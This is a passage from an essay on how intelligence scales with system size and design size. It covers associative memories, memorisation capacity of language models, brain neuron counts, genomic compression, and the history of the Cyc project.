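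*Hopfield Networks is All You Need* (Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues, 2020) extended this to neurons that can take any value instead of just two. To update its state, the network measures the overlap with every stored pattern and turns the overlaps into weights that add up to 1, with the largest overlaps getting most of the weight. The new state is the weighted average of the patterns. One update is usually enough to recall a pattern. The number of patterns the network can store again grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, but it starts very small. In one of the paper's examples, with 75 dimensions, the theorem guarantees only about 11 patterns.

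The same update is the attention step in transformers, the design behind most current language models. The stored patterns correspond to the tokens the model has processed so far. Dehghani notes that the equivalence is exact only when the vectors used for matching are the same as the vectors returned, whereas transformers generally learn separate vectors for each. Transformers also have many other parts, and they pass their input through a series of different layers instead of repeating one update until the result settles.

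In attention, exponential capacity lets a fairly short vector pick out one entry from a very long list. The model still has to store the whole list, which grows by one entry with every token.

### Counting connections instead of neurons

The superlinear growth disappears when system size is measured by the number of connections. In *Large Associative Memory Problem in Neurobiology and Machine Learning* (2020), Krotov and Hopfield explain that N neurons have at most N² pairwise connections, and a biological synapse holds only a few bits (one study estimated 2.7 to 4.7). Since a pattern takes about N bits, these connections can store only about N unrelated patterns. A network that stores far more must be keeping the information somewhere other than these connections.

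At degree 3, the network can either use three-way connections, with a separate strength for each group of three neurons, or keep pairwise connections and add one hidden neuron per pattern, connected to all N original neurons. The table applies the error-free formula to both.

| Design, with N = 1,000 | Patterns | Connections | Bits stored per connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree 2, pairwise | 72 | 499,500 | 0.14 |
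| Degree 3, three-way | 24,100 | 166 million | 0.15 |
| Degree 4, four-way | 4.8 million | 41 billion | 0.12 |
| Degree 3, one hidden neuron per pattern | 24,100 | 24 million | 1 |

Going from degree 2 to degree 3 multiplies the number of patterns by more than 300, but also multiplies the number of connections by almost exactly the same factor. In the version with hidden neurons, each connection holds one bit of one pattern, so the network is little more than a list with a good search method. It has about 25,100 neurons, including the hidden ones, and stores slightly less than one pattern per neuron. An exponential network built this way would need 10<sup>150</sup> hidden neurons to store 10<sup>150</sup> patterns.

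In an earlier test, Hopfield kept only the sign of each connection, so that it could hold at most one bit, and a network of 100 neurons stored about a quarter of a bit per connection. The limit of 2N patterns for pairwise networks is equivalent to 2 bits per connection, counting the two directions separately. According to *The storage capacity of Potts models for semantic memory retrieval*, it is widely believed but not proved that memories of this general type can hold at most a fraction of a bit per synapse.

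Two more recent designs seem to escape the limit. *A Biologically Plausible Dense Associative Memory with Exponential Capacity* (Kafraj, Krotov and Latham, 2026) describes a network with pairwise connections whose capacity is exponential in the number of hidden neurons. With 50 hidden neurons, it stored 60,000 images of handwritten digits as 57,913 distinct stable states. However, every stable state is a combination of the same 50 components. Choosing the components fixes all the combinations, so the network can't store an exponential number of unrelated patterns. The set of stable states has a short description for its size, as a million repetitions of "01" does. The recalled digits are also recognisable but not exact copies.

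*Neuron-Astrocyte Associative Memory* (2023) reports that storage grows faster than linearly with the number of neurons in a model that includes astrocytes, brain cells that make contact with many synapses. The model stores memories in the strengths of signalling pathways inside the astrocytes, so a fair count of its size would include those pathways as well as the neurons.

### Bits per parameter in language models

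The parameters of a language model are roughly its connections, and several groups have measured how much each one can store. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) used made-up facts and found a limit of about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters can hold 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain together. Nanochat's 561 million parameters would hold about 140 megabytes of facts, an eighth of the space the parameters take up.

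Each fact had to appear about 1,000 times in training for a model to hold 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. With 100 appearances, it held 1 bit per parameter. Storing each parameter in 8 bits made almost no difference, but storing it in 4 bits cut the capacity to about 0.7 bits of knowledge per parameter, according to the summary in *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026).

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random data, which can only be memorized, and found that the models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. *Linger and Lose* (2026) applied their method to facts about invented people and found 2.5 to 3.3 bits. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found that small transformers trained on random labels stored about 0.8 bits per parameter.

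Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) tested the exponent most directly in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*. They trained transformers of many sizes on 100,000 random sequences of 100 bits each, with some sequences appearing far more often than others. Capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters (an exponent of about 1), at 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter. They counted a sequence as fully memorised once the model predicted 90% of its bits, so the true number of bits per parameter could be somewhat lower.

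These estimates differ by a factor of about seven, partly because of differences in training time and probably also because of different definitions of a memorised fact. All of them are a few bits or less, the same range as for the much simpler associative memories.

Nguyen and colleagues also found that larger models needed fewer presentations of a random sequence to memorise it, and that models memorised faster as training went on. Partway through some runs, the researchers replaced all the sequences with new random ones. Accuracy fell to chance but recovered much faster than it had first risen, although the old and new sequences had nothing in common. After the switch, a one-layer model with 57 million parameters memorised some sequences after seeing them once.

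Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, dispute the linear relation, which they attribute to short training and poorly tuned settings. They searched for the smallest one-layer transformer that could perfectly memorise a given set of random facts, using sets of 45 to 49,920 facts. The number of facts memorised grew exponentially with the model's width (the length of the vector that represents each token). Adding layers at a fixed width helped less, as capacity grew more slowly than the number of layers.

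The exponential result depends on what counts as size. Each name that appears in the facts has its own row of numbers in a table, so the table grows as new names are added. Suppose the number of names grows in proportion to the number of facts, F. Since the width grows as log F, the table contains on the order of F × log F parameters. Picking the right answer from about F names takes about log F bits, so the facts also contain on the order of F × log F bits, and the number of bits per parameter is again roughly constant. The result could still matter for model design because it suggests that the parts outside the table can be very small.

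### How many labellings a network can fit

Another measure of capacity is the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. A neural network's VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs for which the network can produce every possible list of yes-or-no answers by changing its parameters. A straight line can divide three suitably placed points into two groups in all eight ways, but it can't do this for any set of four points, so its VC dimension is 3.

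Bartlett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* that, for a common class of networks with W parameters in L layers, the VC dimension lies between constant multiples of W × L × log(W/L) and W × L × log W. Widening a network without adding layers therefore increases its VC dimension only slightly faster than its parameter count. Doubling the number of layers at a fixed width doubles both W and L, which roughly quadruples the VC dimension. The VC dimension then grows with an exponent of about 2, even when size is measured in parameters.

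This growth needs parameters of unlimited precision. Labelling m inputs in every possible way takes 2<sup>m</sup> settings of the network. If each parameter has 16 bits, W parameters have at most 2<sup>16W</sup> settings, so the VC dimension can't exceed 16W however many layers the network has. The same reasoning applies to a theorem cited by Basareh and colleagues, which says that a transformer needs only about √F parameters to memorise F facts. Even if each fact is a single yes or no, the parameters must then hold about √F bits each.

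### Why storage is not intelligence

A one-terabyte hard drive holds about 8 trillion bits, over 500 times Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate of what a model with 7 billion parameters can store, but it can't answer a question whose answer isn't already on it. Capacity tests use random data because no general rule can help a system memorize it, so they don't measure the ability to handle new cases, which is most of what people want from an intelligent system.

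Krotov and Hopfield's experiments suggest that capacity may matter little for recognising new images. They trained dense memories to recognise handwritten digits in images of 784 pixels. For 784 neurons, the error-free formula gives a capacity of about 59 patterns at degree 2 and 15,400 at degree 3. Yet the error rate on new images was about 1.6% at degree 2 and only slightly lower at degree 3. Higher degrees have far more capacity still, but intermediate degrees performed best. The formula is only a rough guide to these networks, because they learned 2,000 patterns of their own instead of storing given ones.

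A high VC dimension can be a drawback. A network that can fit any labels can also fit random ones, so a perfect score on the training examples is not evidence that it has found a rule.

Models can also begin to generalise when they can no longer store all their training data. Morris and colleagues found that language models memorise their training data until they reach capacity, then begin to generalise as the amount of data grows further. Something similar happens in diffusion models, which generate images. In a small example from *Modern Methods in Associative Memory* (2025), a model trained on two data points reproduced them. With nine, it began to produce stable outputs that matched none of its training data. These would count as false memories in a Hopfield network, but *Memorization to Generalization* (2025) identifies them as the first sign that a diffusion model is learning to make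 something new.

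## Animal brains and genomes

An animal's system size (the number of neurons or connections in its brain) and design size (the size of its genome) are only rough guides to its intelligence. Brains do much more than store patterns, and evolution has enlarged them in several different ways.

### Counting neurons by dissolving the brain

Until about 2005, researchers mostly compared species by brain mass or volume, because counting the neurons in a whole brain took too long. The usual method, counting cells under a microscope, worked well only in uniform regions. In Scientific American, the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel recalls that she avoided this problem by extracting the cells' nuclei and counting those. Every brain cell has one nucleus, so the two counts are equal.

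Her method turns the brain into a liquid:

1. Dissolve the tissue in detergent, which breaks up the cells but leaves their nuclei whole.
2. Shake the liquid until the nuclei are evenly spread.
3. Count the nuclei in a few tiny samples and multiply up. At one nucleus per nanolitre, a litre contains a billion.
4. Stain the nuclei for NeuN, a protein found in nearly all neurons, to see what share of the cells are neurons.

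*Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* reports that the newer method's results agree with careful counts by the older method and take less time to obtain.

These counts showed that the relationship between brain mass and number of neurons differs between groups of mammals. In rodents, brain mass grows as the number of neurons to the power of about 1.5 to 1.6, so a brain with ten times as many neurons is 32 to 40 times as heavy. In primates, mass grows almost in proportion to the number of neurons. A primate brain 11 times as heavy as another has about 10 times as many neurons, according to figures from Herculano-Houzel's team quoted in *Why are primate brains smarter than rodent brains of the same size?* (Bownds, 2007).

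One reason is that larger rodent brains seem to have larger neurons (Azevedo, 2009). Another is that white matter, which contains the long-distance connections, expands much faster in rodents than in primates as the cortex gains neurons, as Ventura-Antunes, Mota and Herculano-Houzel (2013) found in *Different scaling of white matter volume, cortical connectivity, and gyrification*.

The rodent rule gives an absurd result for a brain with the usual human estimate of 86 billion neurons. A mouse brain has about 75 million neurons and weighs about 0.5 grams, according to *Physical principles for scalable neural recording*. A rat brain has 200 million and weighs 2 grams, according to *Connectomes*. Scaling each of them up to 86 billion neurons gives these weights:

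| Starting point | Exponent 1.5 | Exponent 1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 19 kg | 39 kg |
| Rat | 18 kg | 33 kg |

The range is wide because the calculation scales up so far that a small change in the exponent roughly doubles the answer. Azevedo reports that a rodent-type brain with 100 billion neurons would weigh over 45 kilograms. That comes to about 35 kilograms for 86 billion neurons, which is within the range.

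The primate rule predicts a brain weight of 1.45 kilograms for 100 billion neurons, or about 1.25 kilograms for 86 billion. Human brains weigh about 1.5 kilograms. Herculano-Houzel (2012), in *The remarkable, yet not extraordinary, human brain as a scaled-up primate brain*, therefore treats the human brain as an enlarged but ordinary primate brain. A rodent-type brain of the same weight would have only about 11 billion neurons.

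The figure of 86 billion neurons in the human brain is uncertain. Goriely (2024) argues in *Eighty-six billion and counting* that the evidence allows anything from 61 to 99 billion. A rodent-type brain with that many neurons would weigh between about 21 and 44 kilograms, which is still far more than a human brain weighs.

### Neuron counts and ability across species

An older explanation of human intelligence was relative brain size, which compares the size of an animal's brain with the size expected for its body. The human brain is about seven times as large as expected for a mammal of our body size. However, *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* points out that this measure ranks capuchin monkeys above gorillas, which have greater cognitive ability.

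The total number of neurons isn't a reliable measure of intelligence either, because elephants have more than humans do. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reported 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times the human figure. About 251 billion of them were in the cerebellum, a region best known for coordinating movement. The elephant's cerebral cortex, the region most involved in reasoning and planning, had only 5.6 billion, compared with about 16.3 billion in a human's.

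Counting only the neurons in the cortex puts humans back ahead of elephants. However, choosing which region to count makes it easier to fit the theory to the counts. An independent test of ability would help, but elephants are hard to test. In Nautilus' *The Paradox of the Elephant Brain*, Herculano-Houzel suggests that an elephant failed a self-control task because it had too few neurons in the front of its cortex, but she allows that it may not have cared about the food.

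According to *Econeurobiology and brain development in children*, gorillas have about 30 billion neurons, roughly a third of the human number. This fits the idea that more neurons mean more intelligence, but we can't calculate a scaling exponent from it because nobody has a way to measure how many times more intelligent humans are than gorillas.

According to *Bird brains*, songbirds and parrots have about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same size, and a larger proportion of those neurons are in the forebrain. *Recent developments in parrot cognition* reports that, among bird species, innovation increases with the number of neurons in the pallium, the outer part of the forebrain. Innovation also increases with brain size, so this doesn't show which of the two matters.

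Ravens' intelligence is the hardest to explain by any simple count. They do about as well as great apes on a range of physical and social tests, according to *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*. A raven's brain weighs around 15 grams. By the primate rule, a brain of that weight would have about 1 billion neurons, but birds fit in about twice as many, so the raven probably has about 2 billion, a fifteenth of the gorilla's total. Either the number of neurons matters much less than how they are arranged, or the tests miss most of what a gorilla's extra neurons do. Birds' smaller neurons could also help, since signals travel shorter distances.

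### Brain size and test scores in humans

Comparing people with each other avoids some of these problems, because they can all take the same test. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky cites a correlation of about 0.3 between brain size and IQ, from a 2005 meta-analysis by Michael McDaniel. Larger studies have found weaker correlations. Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues put it at 0.24 in a 2015 meta-analysis of 88 studies with over 8,000 people. Gideon Nave and colleagues found 0.19 in *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?* (2019), using brain scans of 13,608 people from the UK Biobank, a British health study. The Biobank's reasoning test has only 13 questions and lasts two minutes, which probably makes the correlation look weaker than it is.

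A correlation of 0.19 means brain volume accounts for about 4% of the variation in IQ scores, and a correlation of 0.3 means 9%. One standard deviation of brain volume is about 10% of the average, so people whose brains are 10% larger score about 3 to 4.5 IQ points higher on average. Yudkowsky notes that childhood nutrition or disease could explain some of this difference.

These differences may have little to do with the number of neurons. *When larger brains do not have more neurons* compared 19 male mice of the same age. Their neuron counts varied 1.63-fold, but the mice with larger brains didn't have more neurons. Similarly, the primate rule describes differences between species and may not hold between two people.

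### How much design a genome can hold

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four letters and so takes 2 bits, which makes about 775 megabytes. The genome can specify at most that much about the brain, and it also has to specify the rest of the body.

The human brain has on the order of 100 trillion connections. In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, Zador (2019) calculates that listing them all would take 3.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits, because it takes about 37 bits to specify which of 100 billion neurons each connection targets. That is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. For comparison, nanochat's parameters take up nearly 3,000 times as much space as its code.

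The genome of the worm *C. elegans* could easily hold a complete list of the connections between the worm's neurons. The worm has 302 neurons, and a table showing which connect to which needs only about 90,000 bits. Its genome can hold about 200 million bits, according to Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*. The human genome is about 31 times as long as the worm's, but the human brain has nearly 300 million times as many neurons. The genomes of large-brained animals must therefore contain rules for wiring neurons, such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours", that can wire a network of any size.

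A genome's length is a poor guide to how much useful design it contains. Zador mentions that the marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times as long as ours. Much of the lungfish's DNA consists of repeated sequences, which add very little to the genome's description length.

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil used the size of the genome to argue that the brain's design is fairly simple. Gizmodo's *Ray Kurzweil does not understand the brain*, a critical post by the biologist PZ Myers, sets out the arithmetic. Kurzweil began with about 800 million bytes and removed the redundancy, which left about 50 million. He assigned half of that to the brain and equated it with a million lines of code. Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick* quotes his conclusion that the brain is "at least 100 million times simpler than it appears". He also argued that the brain's structure is repetitive,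 saying that the cerebellum repeats one module of four types of neurons about ten billion times.

Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, replied that the amount of information in a seed doesn't limit the complexity of the process it starts. Genes produce proteins and cells that interact with each other and their surroundings, and these interactions produce the brain's structure. Myers compared Kurzweil's argument to counting the transistors in an Intel processor and concluding that Microsoft Word must be simple. He also objected that repeated neurons aren't identical, because each pyramidal neuron, a common type in the cortex, has its own shape and connections.

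*Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) mostly sides with Myers, on the grounds that a brain never exists apart from its environment. The visual cortex needs visual input to develop properly, and the language areas need to hear language.

Kurzweil is right about description length, but only for the part of the brain's structure that doesn't come from outside. If the brain developed by fixed rules with no outside input, its full description could hardly be longer than that of the genome plus those rules, however complicated the interactions were. Interactions add information only when they bring in something new, such as sensory experience or random variation. The comparison with Microsoft Word fails because Word reaches the processor from outside, like what a brain learns, which belongs under system size. Random differences between neurons increase description length, but they don't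 necessarily make the brain more capable.

Myers is right that a short description can still be very hard to use. The genome works only inside a living cell, much as nanochat's code works only with PyTorch. Running the genome as a program would also require simulating the chemistry of a growing embryo, which could take an enormous amount of computation. Kurzweil replied that he had never proposed to reverse-engineer the brain from the genome. A million lines of code may be a reasonable guess at the size of the brain's design, but people would still have to work out what to write.

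### Squeezing a network through a small genome

Zador calls the gap between the genome and the brain's wiring the "genomic bottleneck" and suggests it could be an advantage. A small genome can't store the details of every task an animal's ancestors faced, so it may favour wiring rules that work for many tasks.

Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues tested this with two artificial networks. The larger one does a task, such as recognising handwritten digits. The smaller one acts as the genome. It takes the labels of two neurons in the larger network and outputs the strength of their connection. In each round, the large network is trained on the task for a while, then the small network is trained to predict the resulting connection strengths. Those predictions become the large network's starting point for the next round.

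For digit recognition, the large network had 636,010 parameters and reached 98% accuracy with ordinary training. A genome of 1,973 parameters, 322 times smaller, produced a network that scored 94% before any training of its own. A 613-parameter genome produced one that scored 79%. When the researchers shuffled the generated connections, accuracy fell to chance, so the genome had captured the pattern of the connections and not just their typical range of strengths.

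Compression reduced performance more on a harder set of colour photographs, where a genome 92 times smaller gave 76% accuracy, compared with 89% after full training. In the video game BeamRider, performance stayed nearly perfect even at about 3,500-fold compression. These compression ratios are far below the 600,000-fold gap in the human brain, although learning can set many of a brain's connections.

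The evidence that compression also helps a network handle new tasks is mixed. A simulated cheetah trained without compression often found odd ways to move, such as tumbling on its head. With compression it ran normally and adapted faster when the researchers increased gravity by half. Passing on only the first layers of a photograph-recognition network, in compressed form, sped up learning on pictures of house numbers. But a network generated from the digit genome learned to recognise clothing more slowly than one that started from random connections. On photographs, the compressed networks started out better but then learned no faster than others.

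In principle, a design like this could grow much more slowly than the network it describes. With N neurons, each label needs about log<sub>2</sub> N binary digits, so doubling the number of neurons adds one digit to each label. Shuvaev and colleagues conclude that the smallest possible genome grows as log N. A genome of that size is enough to tell the neurons apart, but wiring them usefully could require a much larger one.

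*Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025) describes another method, which gives each neuron a level of activity for each of a few genes and stores rules for how the genes interact. With 1,000 neurons and 10 genes, about 20,000 numbers replace a million possible connections. The design still grows in proportion to the number of neurons, because each neuron needs its own list of gene levels.

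In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026) measured how design size changes as a task gets harder. Their networks received a stream of binary digits and had to output whether the last N digits contained an odd or even number of 1s, for every N up to some maximum. Each increase in the maximum added another copy of the same module. With direct training, linking an 80-neuron module to the previous one required 6,400 new connection strengths. When a small network generated those strengths, the number of trained parameters stayed almost constant, and the modular networks still solved the task up to N = 40.

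Capability therefore grew with almost no increase in design size, but the task is unusually well suited to such growth because each step is nearly the same as the last. How far the result applies to brains depends on how much of their work is equally repetitive.

### The argument from human evolution

Yudkowsky uses human evolution to argue that modest changes to a brain's design can greatly increase intelligence. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzees', and Australopithecus, an early relative of humans, also had a much smaller brain than ours. He argues that if enlarging that brain fourfold had been enough to produce a human, humans would have evolved much sooner, because strong selection can change an organ's size quickly. He concludes that most of the improvement must have come from better algorithms, meaning better ways of processing information.

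He also argues from the brain's energy use, which is about 20% of the body's total, that better algorithms must have made additional brain tissue more worthwhile for human ancestors. If a mutation let a brain do the same work with less energy, and extra thinking brought little benefit, brains would evolve to be smaller and the saved energy would go to other uses. Human ancestors' brains grew instead. Economists call a similar effect the Jevons paradox, in which more efficient lighting leads people to spend more on light.

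Neither step yields a scaling exponent, as Yudkowsky acknowledges. But the evidence counts against the idea that steady gains in intelligence need exponentially more hardware, because the whole transition took only a fourfold increase in brain size. The energy argument also concerns reproductive success, which may not track intelligence closely. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than ours.

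The claim that brain size could have changed quickly is the weakest part of the argument. Gorillas need to eat for about 8 hours a day to meet their energy needs, so they might not be able to feed a much larger brain. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* suggests that human ancestors overcame this limit. Cooking is one possible explanation, because it makes food easier to digest. If food limited brain size, then the long delay isn't evidence for better algorithms. Humans could owe much of their advantage to having three times as many neurons as a gorilla, arranged in much the same way.

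Both explanations are compatible with a small change in design. *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor* attributes the growth of the human brain mainly to changes in the activity of a few regulatory genes, which extended the fetal brain's fast growth into infancy. Zador sees no evidence that human brains use any basic principle that mouse brains lack. But a design change that takes few bits to describe can still take a long time to find. The neocortex's basic organisation is about 100 million years old, while modern humans appeared only a few hundred thousand years ago.

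### Culture and accumulated knowledge

Culture also explains much of the gap between what humans and chimpanzees have achieved. Farming began about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. People have since become able to do far more, while human brains and genomes, and therefore the system size and design size of an individual brain, have changed little. The moon landing is poor evidence of what a single brain can do, because it required calculus and rocket engines, which nobody invents alone in one lifetime.

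Leaving out culture could make ability seem to increase with brain size much faster than it does. Suppose achievement were proportional to individual ability multiplied by accumulated knowledge, and humans had 3 times the ability of gorillas and 1,000 times the knowledge. Humans would then achieve 3,000 times as much. Someone who attributed this whole difference to humans having three times as many neurons would calculate a scaling exponent of about 7.3, when the true exponent for ability was 1.

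Yudkowsky accepts that population, language and writing explain part of the difference, but doubts that they can be separated from intelligence. Even if chimpanzees could pass skills directly from brain to brain, he says, they would probably never understand linear algebra. This seems right. Human culture required some change in the brain, but we can't infer from this how much that change would have achieved without culture.

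The ability to accumulate knowledge might also be a threshold that a species crosses only once. Further improvements to the brain would then bring much smaller gains than crossing it did. Yudkowsky replies that humans may be only slightly past the threshold, since they pass on skills slowly and imperfectly, whereas AI systems could copy a complete skill in one step. He concedes that going from no accumulation to a little might matter more than going from a little to a lot, but he argues that the printing press, which came long after speech and writing, seems to have led to larger gains than either of them.

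## Cyc and the claim that software complexity slows AI

In 1984 the computer scientist Doug Lenat set out to give a computer the everyday knowledge that people absorb from their culture. He had a team write it down, one statement at a time. The project, Cyc, lasted about 40 years and is the clearest test so far of whether a system becomes more intelligent as people enlarge its hand-written design.

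Lenat wanted to fix the weaknesses of expert systems, programs that apply hand-written rules to a narrow job such as diagnosing infections. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) named two in *CYC*. Expert systems were brittle, meaning they failed on cases their builders hadn't foreseen, and adding knowledge to them took a lot of labour. The researchers blamed both on a lack of common sense, meaning the things an encyclopedia assumes its readers already know, such as that nobody can be in two places at once.

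### How Cyc draws a conclusion

Cyc stores its knowledge as statements of logic, and a program called an inference engine combines them to reach conclusions. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, calls this a very classic approach that Aristotle and Leibniz would have found familiar. One of Cyc's statements, according to a column in Cognitive World, is "If you own something, you own all its parts". In simplified notation, it looks like this:

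if owns(x, y) and part(z, y), then owns(x, z)

Suppose Cyc also contains owns(Ann, car) and part(engine, car). The inference engine matches x to Ann, y to the car and z to the engine, and concludes that Ann owns the engine. Given part(piston, engine), it can apply the rule again to conclude that she owns the piston. If Ann had leased the engine, the conclusion that she owns it would be wrong, so such a system must treat its rules as defaults that more specific information can override. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, point out that even "every person has an older mother" must have exceptions, or there would already have been infinitely many people.

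Understanding ordinary text takes many such rules. Lenat and colleagues give the example of a sentence reporting that Napoleon died on St Helena, followed by one reporting that Wellington was saddened. A reader immediately understands that Wellington was still alive and had heard the news. To reach the same conclusion, Cyc needed several rules: people react only to events they know about, they must be alive to know about them, news of famous people spreads widely, and it is especially likely to reach their enemies. The team then added a hierarchy of human goals, including curiosity and self-importance, to explain why anyone would pass the news on.

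### Lenat's forecasts

Lenat expected each new piece of knowledge to take less work to add than the last. The quickest way to add an entry was to copy a similar one and edit it, and a larger collection is more likely to contain a similar one. The program could also suggest entries by analogy. For example, if it had matched bacteria to enemy soldiers and drugs to weapons, it could take a rule about using infiltrators to weaken an enemy from within, propose a medical version, and fill in most of the details.

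Lenat and colleagues reported in their 1985 paper that each article they added from a one-volume encyclopedia of about 30,000 articles still required dozens of new common-sense entries. They guessed that this would fall to about 0.1 per article after the first few thousand. If so, the last 27,000 articles would need only about 2,700 new entries in total. They estimated that the whole encyclopedia would take about 150 person-years at one paragraph per person per day, and they gave themselves roughly a decade to finish it.

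Lenat (1995) described the hand-written knowledge as a critical mass that would allow Cyc to collect more by reading and machine learning, starting in the mid-1990s. He expected Cyc to grow only as fast as people could type until it reached that point, and then to do much of the work itself. Lenat also recalled that he and Mary Shepherd had begun in 1984 knowing they had little chance of success.

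### What 30 million assertions achieved

Cyc eventually reached about 30 million assertions, which took $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work, according to Liu's *Cyc*. The labour was about 13 times the amount forecast for the encyclopedia, and the spending works out at roughly $7 per assertion. Lenat repeatedly predicted that a breakthrough was close, but it never came, Liu writes in a passage reproduced in Tsai's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025).

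If each assertion takes 50 characters, 30 million assertions would take up 1.5 gigabytes. That is nearly 4,000 times the size of nanochat's code and slightly more than the size of its trained parameters. Training set nanochat's parameters, but Cyc's builders had to supply its contents by hand, so Cyc's design size was almost as large as its system size.

The number of assertions in Cyc is a poor measure of how much knowledge it contains. Suppose Cyc needed the fact that no mouse is a moose, and the equivalent fact for every other pair among 10,000 groups of animals. Writing these out separately would take about 50 million assertions. Its developers could replace nearly all of them with a single rule that two groups have no members in common unless one is known to contain the other. A better-organised Cyc could therefore be smaller and still reach the same conclusions.

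Capability is even harder to measure. Liu finds no evidence that Cyc has general intelligence, and complains that the secrecy of Cycorp, Lenat's company, made matters worse. Without test scores for Cyc at different sizes, nobody outside the company can calculate a scaling exponent, which would show how much each doubling in size helped. The evidence still counts against Lenat's threshold, at least up to 30 million assertions.

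### Why Cyc didn't learn by reading

An example from the 1985 paper suggests why learning from text was so difficult. An encyclopedia article said that grebes, a kind of water bird, have small wings. Lenat and colleagues found six things this could mean in Cyc's language. For instance, the wings could be small compared with a metre stick or with other parts of a grebe's body. The intended meaning was that grebes have smaller wings for their body size than other water birds do.

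A person could choose the right meaning, but a program reading on its own would have to make such choices for almost every sentence. This takes common sense, which the program was supposed to get from reading. Lenat hoped that enough hand-written knowledge would let the program start reading on its own. We can't tell from Cyc's history whether 30 million assertions were still too few or whether precise logical statements are the wrong form for the knowledge that readers use.

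Language models avoid this problem because they can learn from a sentence without first translating it into an unambiguous statement. They only have to predict the next token, and they can gradually learn from the surrounding text which meanings are likely.

Adding knowledge also makes reasoning slower. If 10 statements could apply at each step of a five-step argument, there are 100,000 possible chains to search. With 20 per step there are 3.2 million, so doubling the relevant knowledge multiplies the number of chains by 32. Lenat and Marcus acknowledge that an inference engine runs much too slowly if its language can express everything that English can. They report that Cyc uses workarounds that let it reason in a highly expressive logic in real time.

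### The case for Cyc

Cyc's defenders value it mainly because people can check its reasoning. It can show every step behind an answer and where each piece of knowledge came from. Lenat and Marcus contrast this with answers they got from ChatGPT in 2023. It wrote that Romeo kills himself at the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, and then that there was no way to know whether he dies during the play. They proposed combining the breadth of a language model with the reliable reasoning of a system like Cyc.

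Language models have improved greatly since then without Cyc's help, so the examples are out of date. The proposal is less dated, because some recent mathematical results by AI used a similar division of labour, with a separate program checking the proofs line by line. But a proof checker needs only a small set of logical rules and definitions, not a large store of common sense.

Cyc also had paying users. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a project with the Cleveland Clinic to find patients for clinical studies. Doctors could type a request such as "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window" (an operation to drain fluid from around the heart), and the system was meant to explain why it chose each patient. Developers first had to add medical knowledge and build a new interface, so Cyc's general knowledge reduced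 the work needed for a new task but didn't eliminate it.

Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* lists the CIA and Goldman Sachs among the organisations that sought Cyc's help. Ramanathan Guha, who worked on the project in its early years and later at Google, credits Cyc with techniques for representing context and reasoning at scale that now affect most people's lives. This legacy is real, but much smaller than Lenat had hoped.

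### The complexity brake

Cyc's slow progress might have been one case of a more general problem. In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (October 2011), Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves argued that the complexity of the mind would hold back AI for a very long time. They were responding to Ray Kurzweil's forecast of a "singularity" by 2045, when ever-smarter machines would surpass all human abilities.

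Allen and Greaves argued that faster computers would not be enough, because someone would also have to write the software. That would require a deep scientific understanding of cognition, which they expected to come slowly. As scientists learn more about a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge to make further progress, and their theories become more complicated. Allen and Greaves called this the complexity brake. Copying a brain wouldn't avoid it, because a copy is little use unless we know how its parts behave. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* highlights their comparison to a diagram of a bird's anatomy, which doesn't explain how the bird flies.

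If each advance took twice as much research as the one before, even exponentially growing research would produce advances only at a steady rate. Allen and Greaves didn't estimate how much more research each advance takes. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015) objects that their evidence is too qualitative to support a date. Progress could be slow and the goal far away, but nobody can tell whether 2045 is too early without measuring both.

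A week later, Kurzweil (2011) complained in *Kurzweil responds* that Allen had ignored the arguments in Kurzweil's 2005 book. One of them was based on the small size of the genome, which limits how much there is to discover but not how long the discovery will take.

Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, disputed the premise more directly, arguing that people can build a working model of something they don't understand, for example by scanning a brain and simulating it.

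Allen and Greaves were clearly wrong to think that understanding human cognition had to come first. By 2026, developers had trained large networks on text and other data, and the networks had become capable enough to prove new mathematical theorems, while the science of human cognition remained very incomplete. Nanochat's code includes no theory of how people remember, reason or understand a sentence. Cannon was right that such understanding wasn't necessary, although brain scans contributed little to this progress.

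The complexity brake may still describe neuroscience fairly. It could also apply to understanding trained models, whose billions of parameters are hard to interpret. But it limits capability only where progress depends on that understanding.

### Running the same software faster

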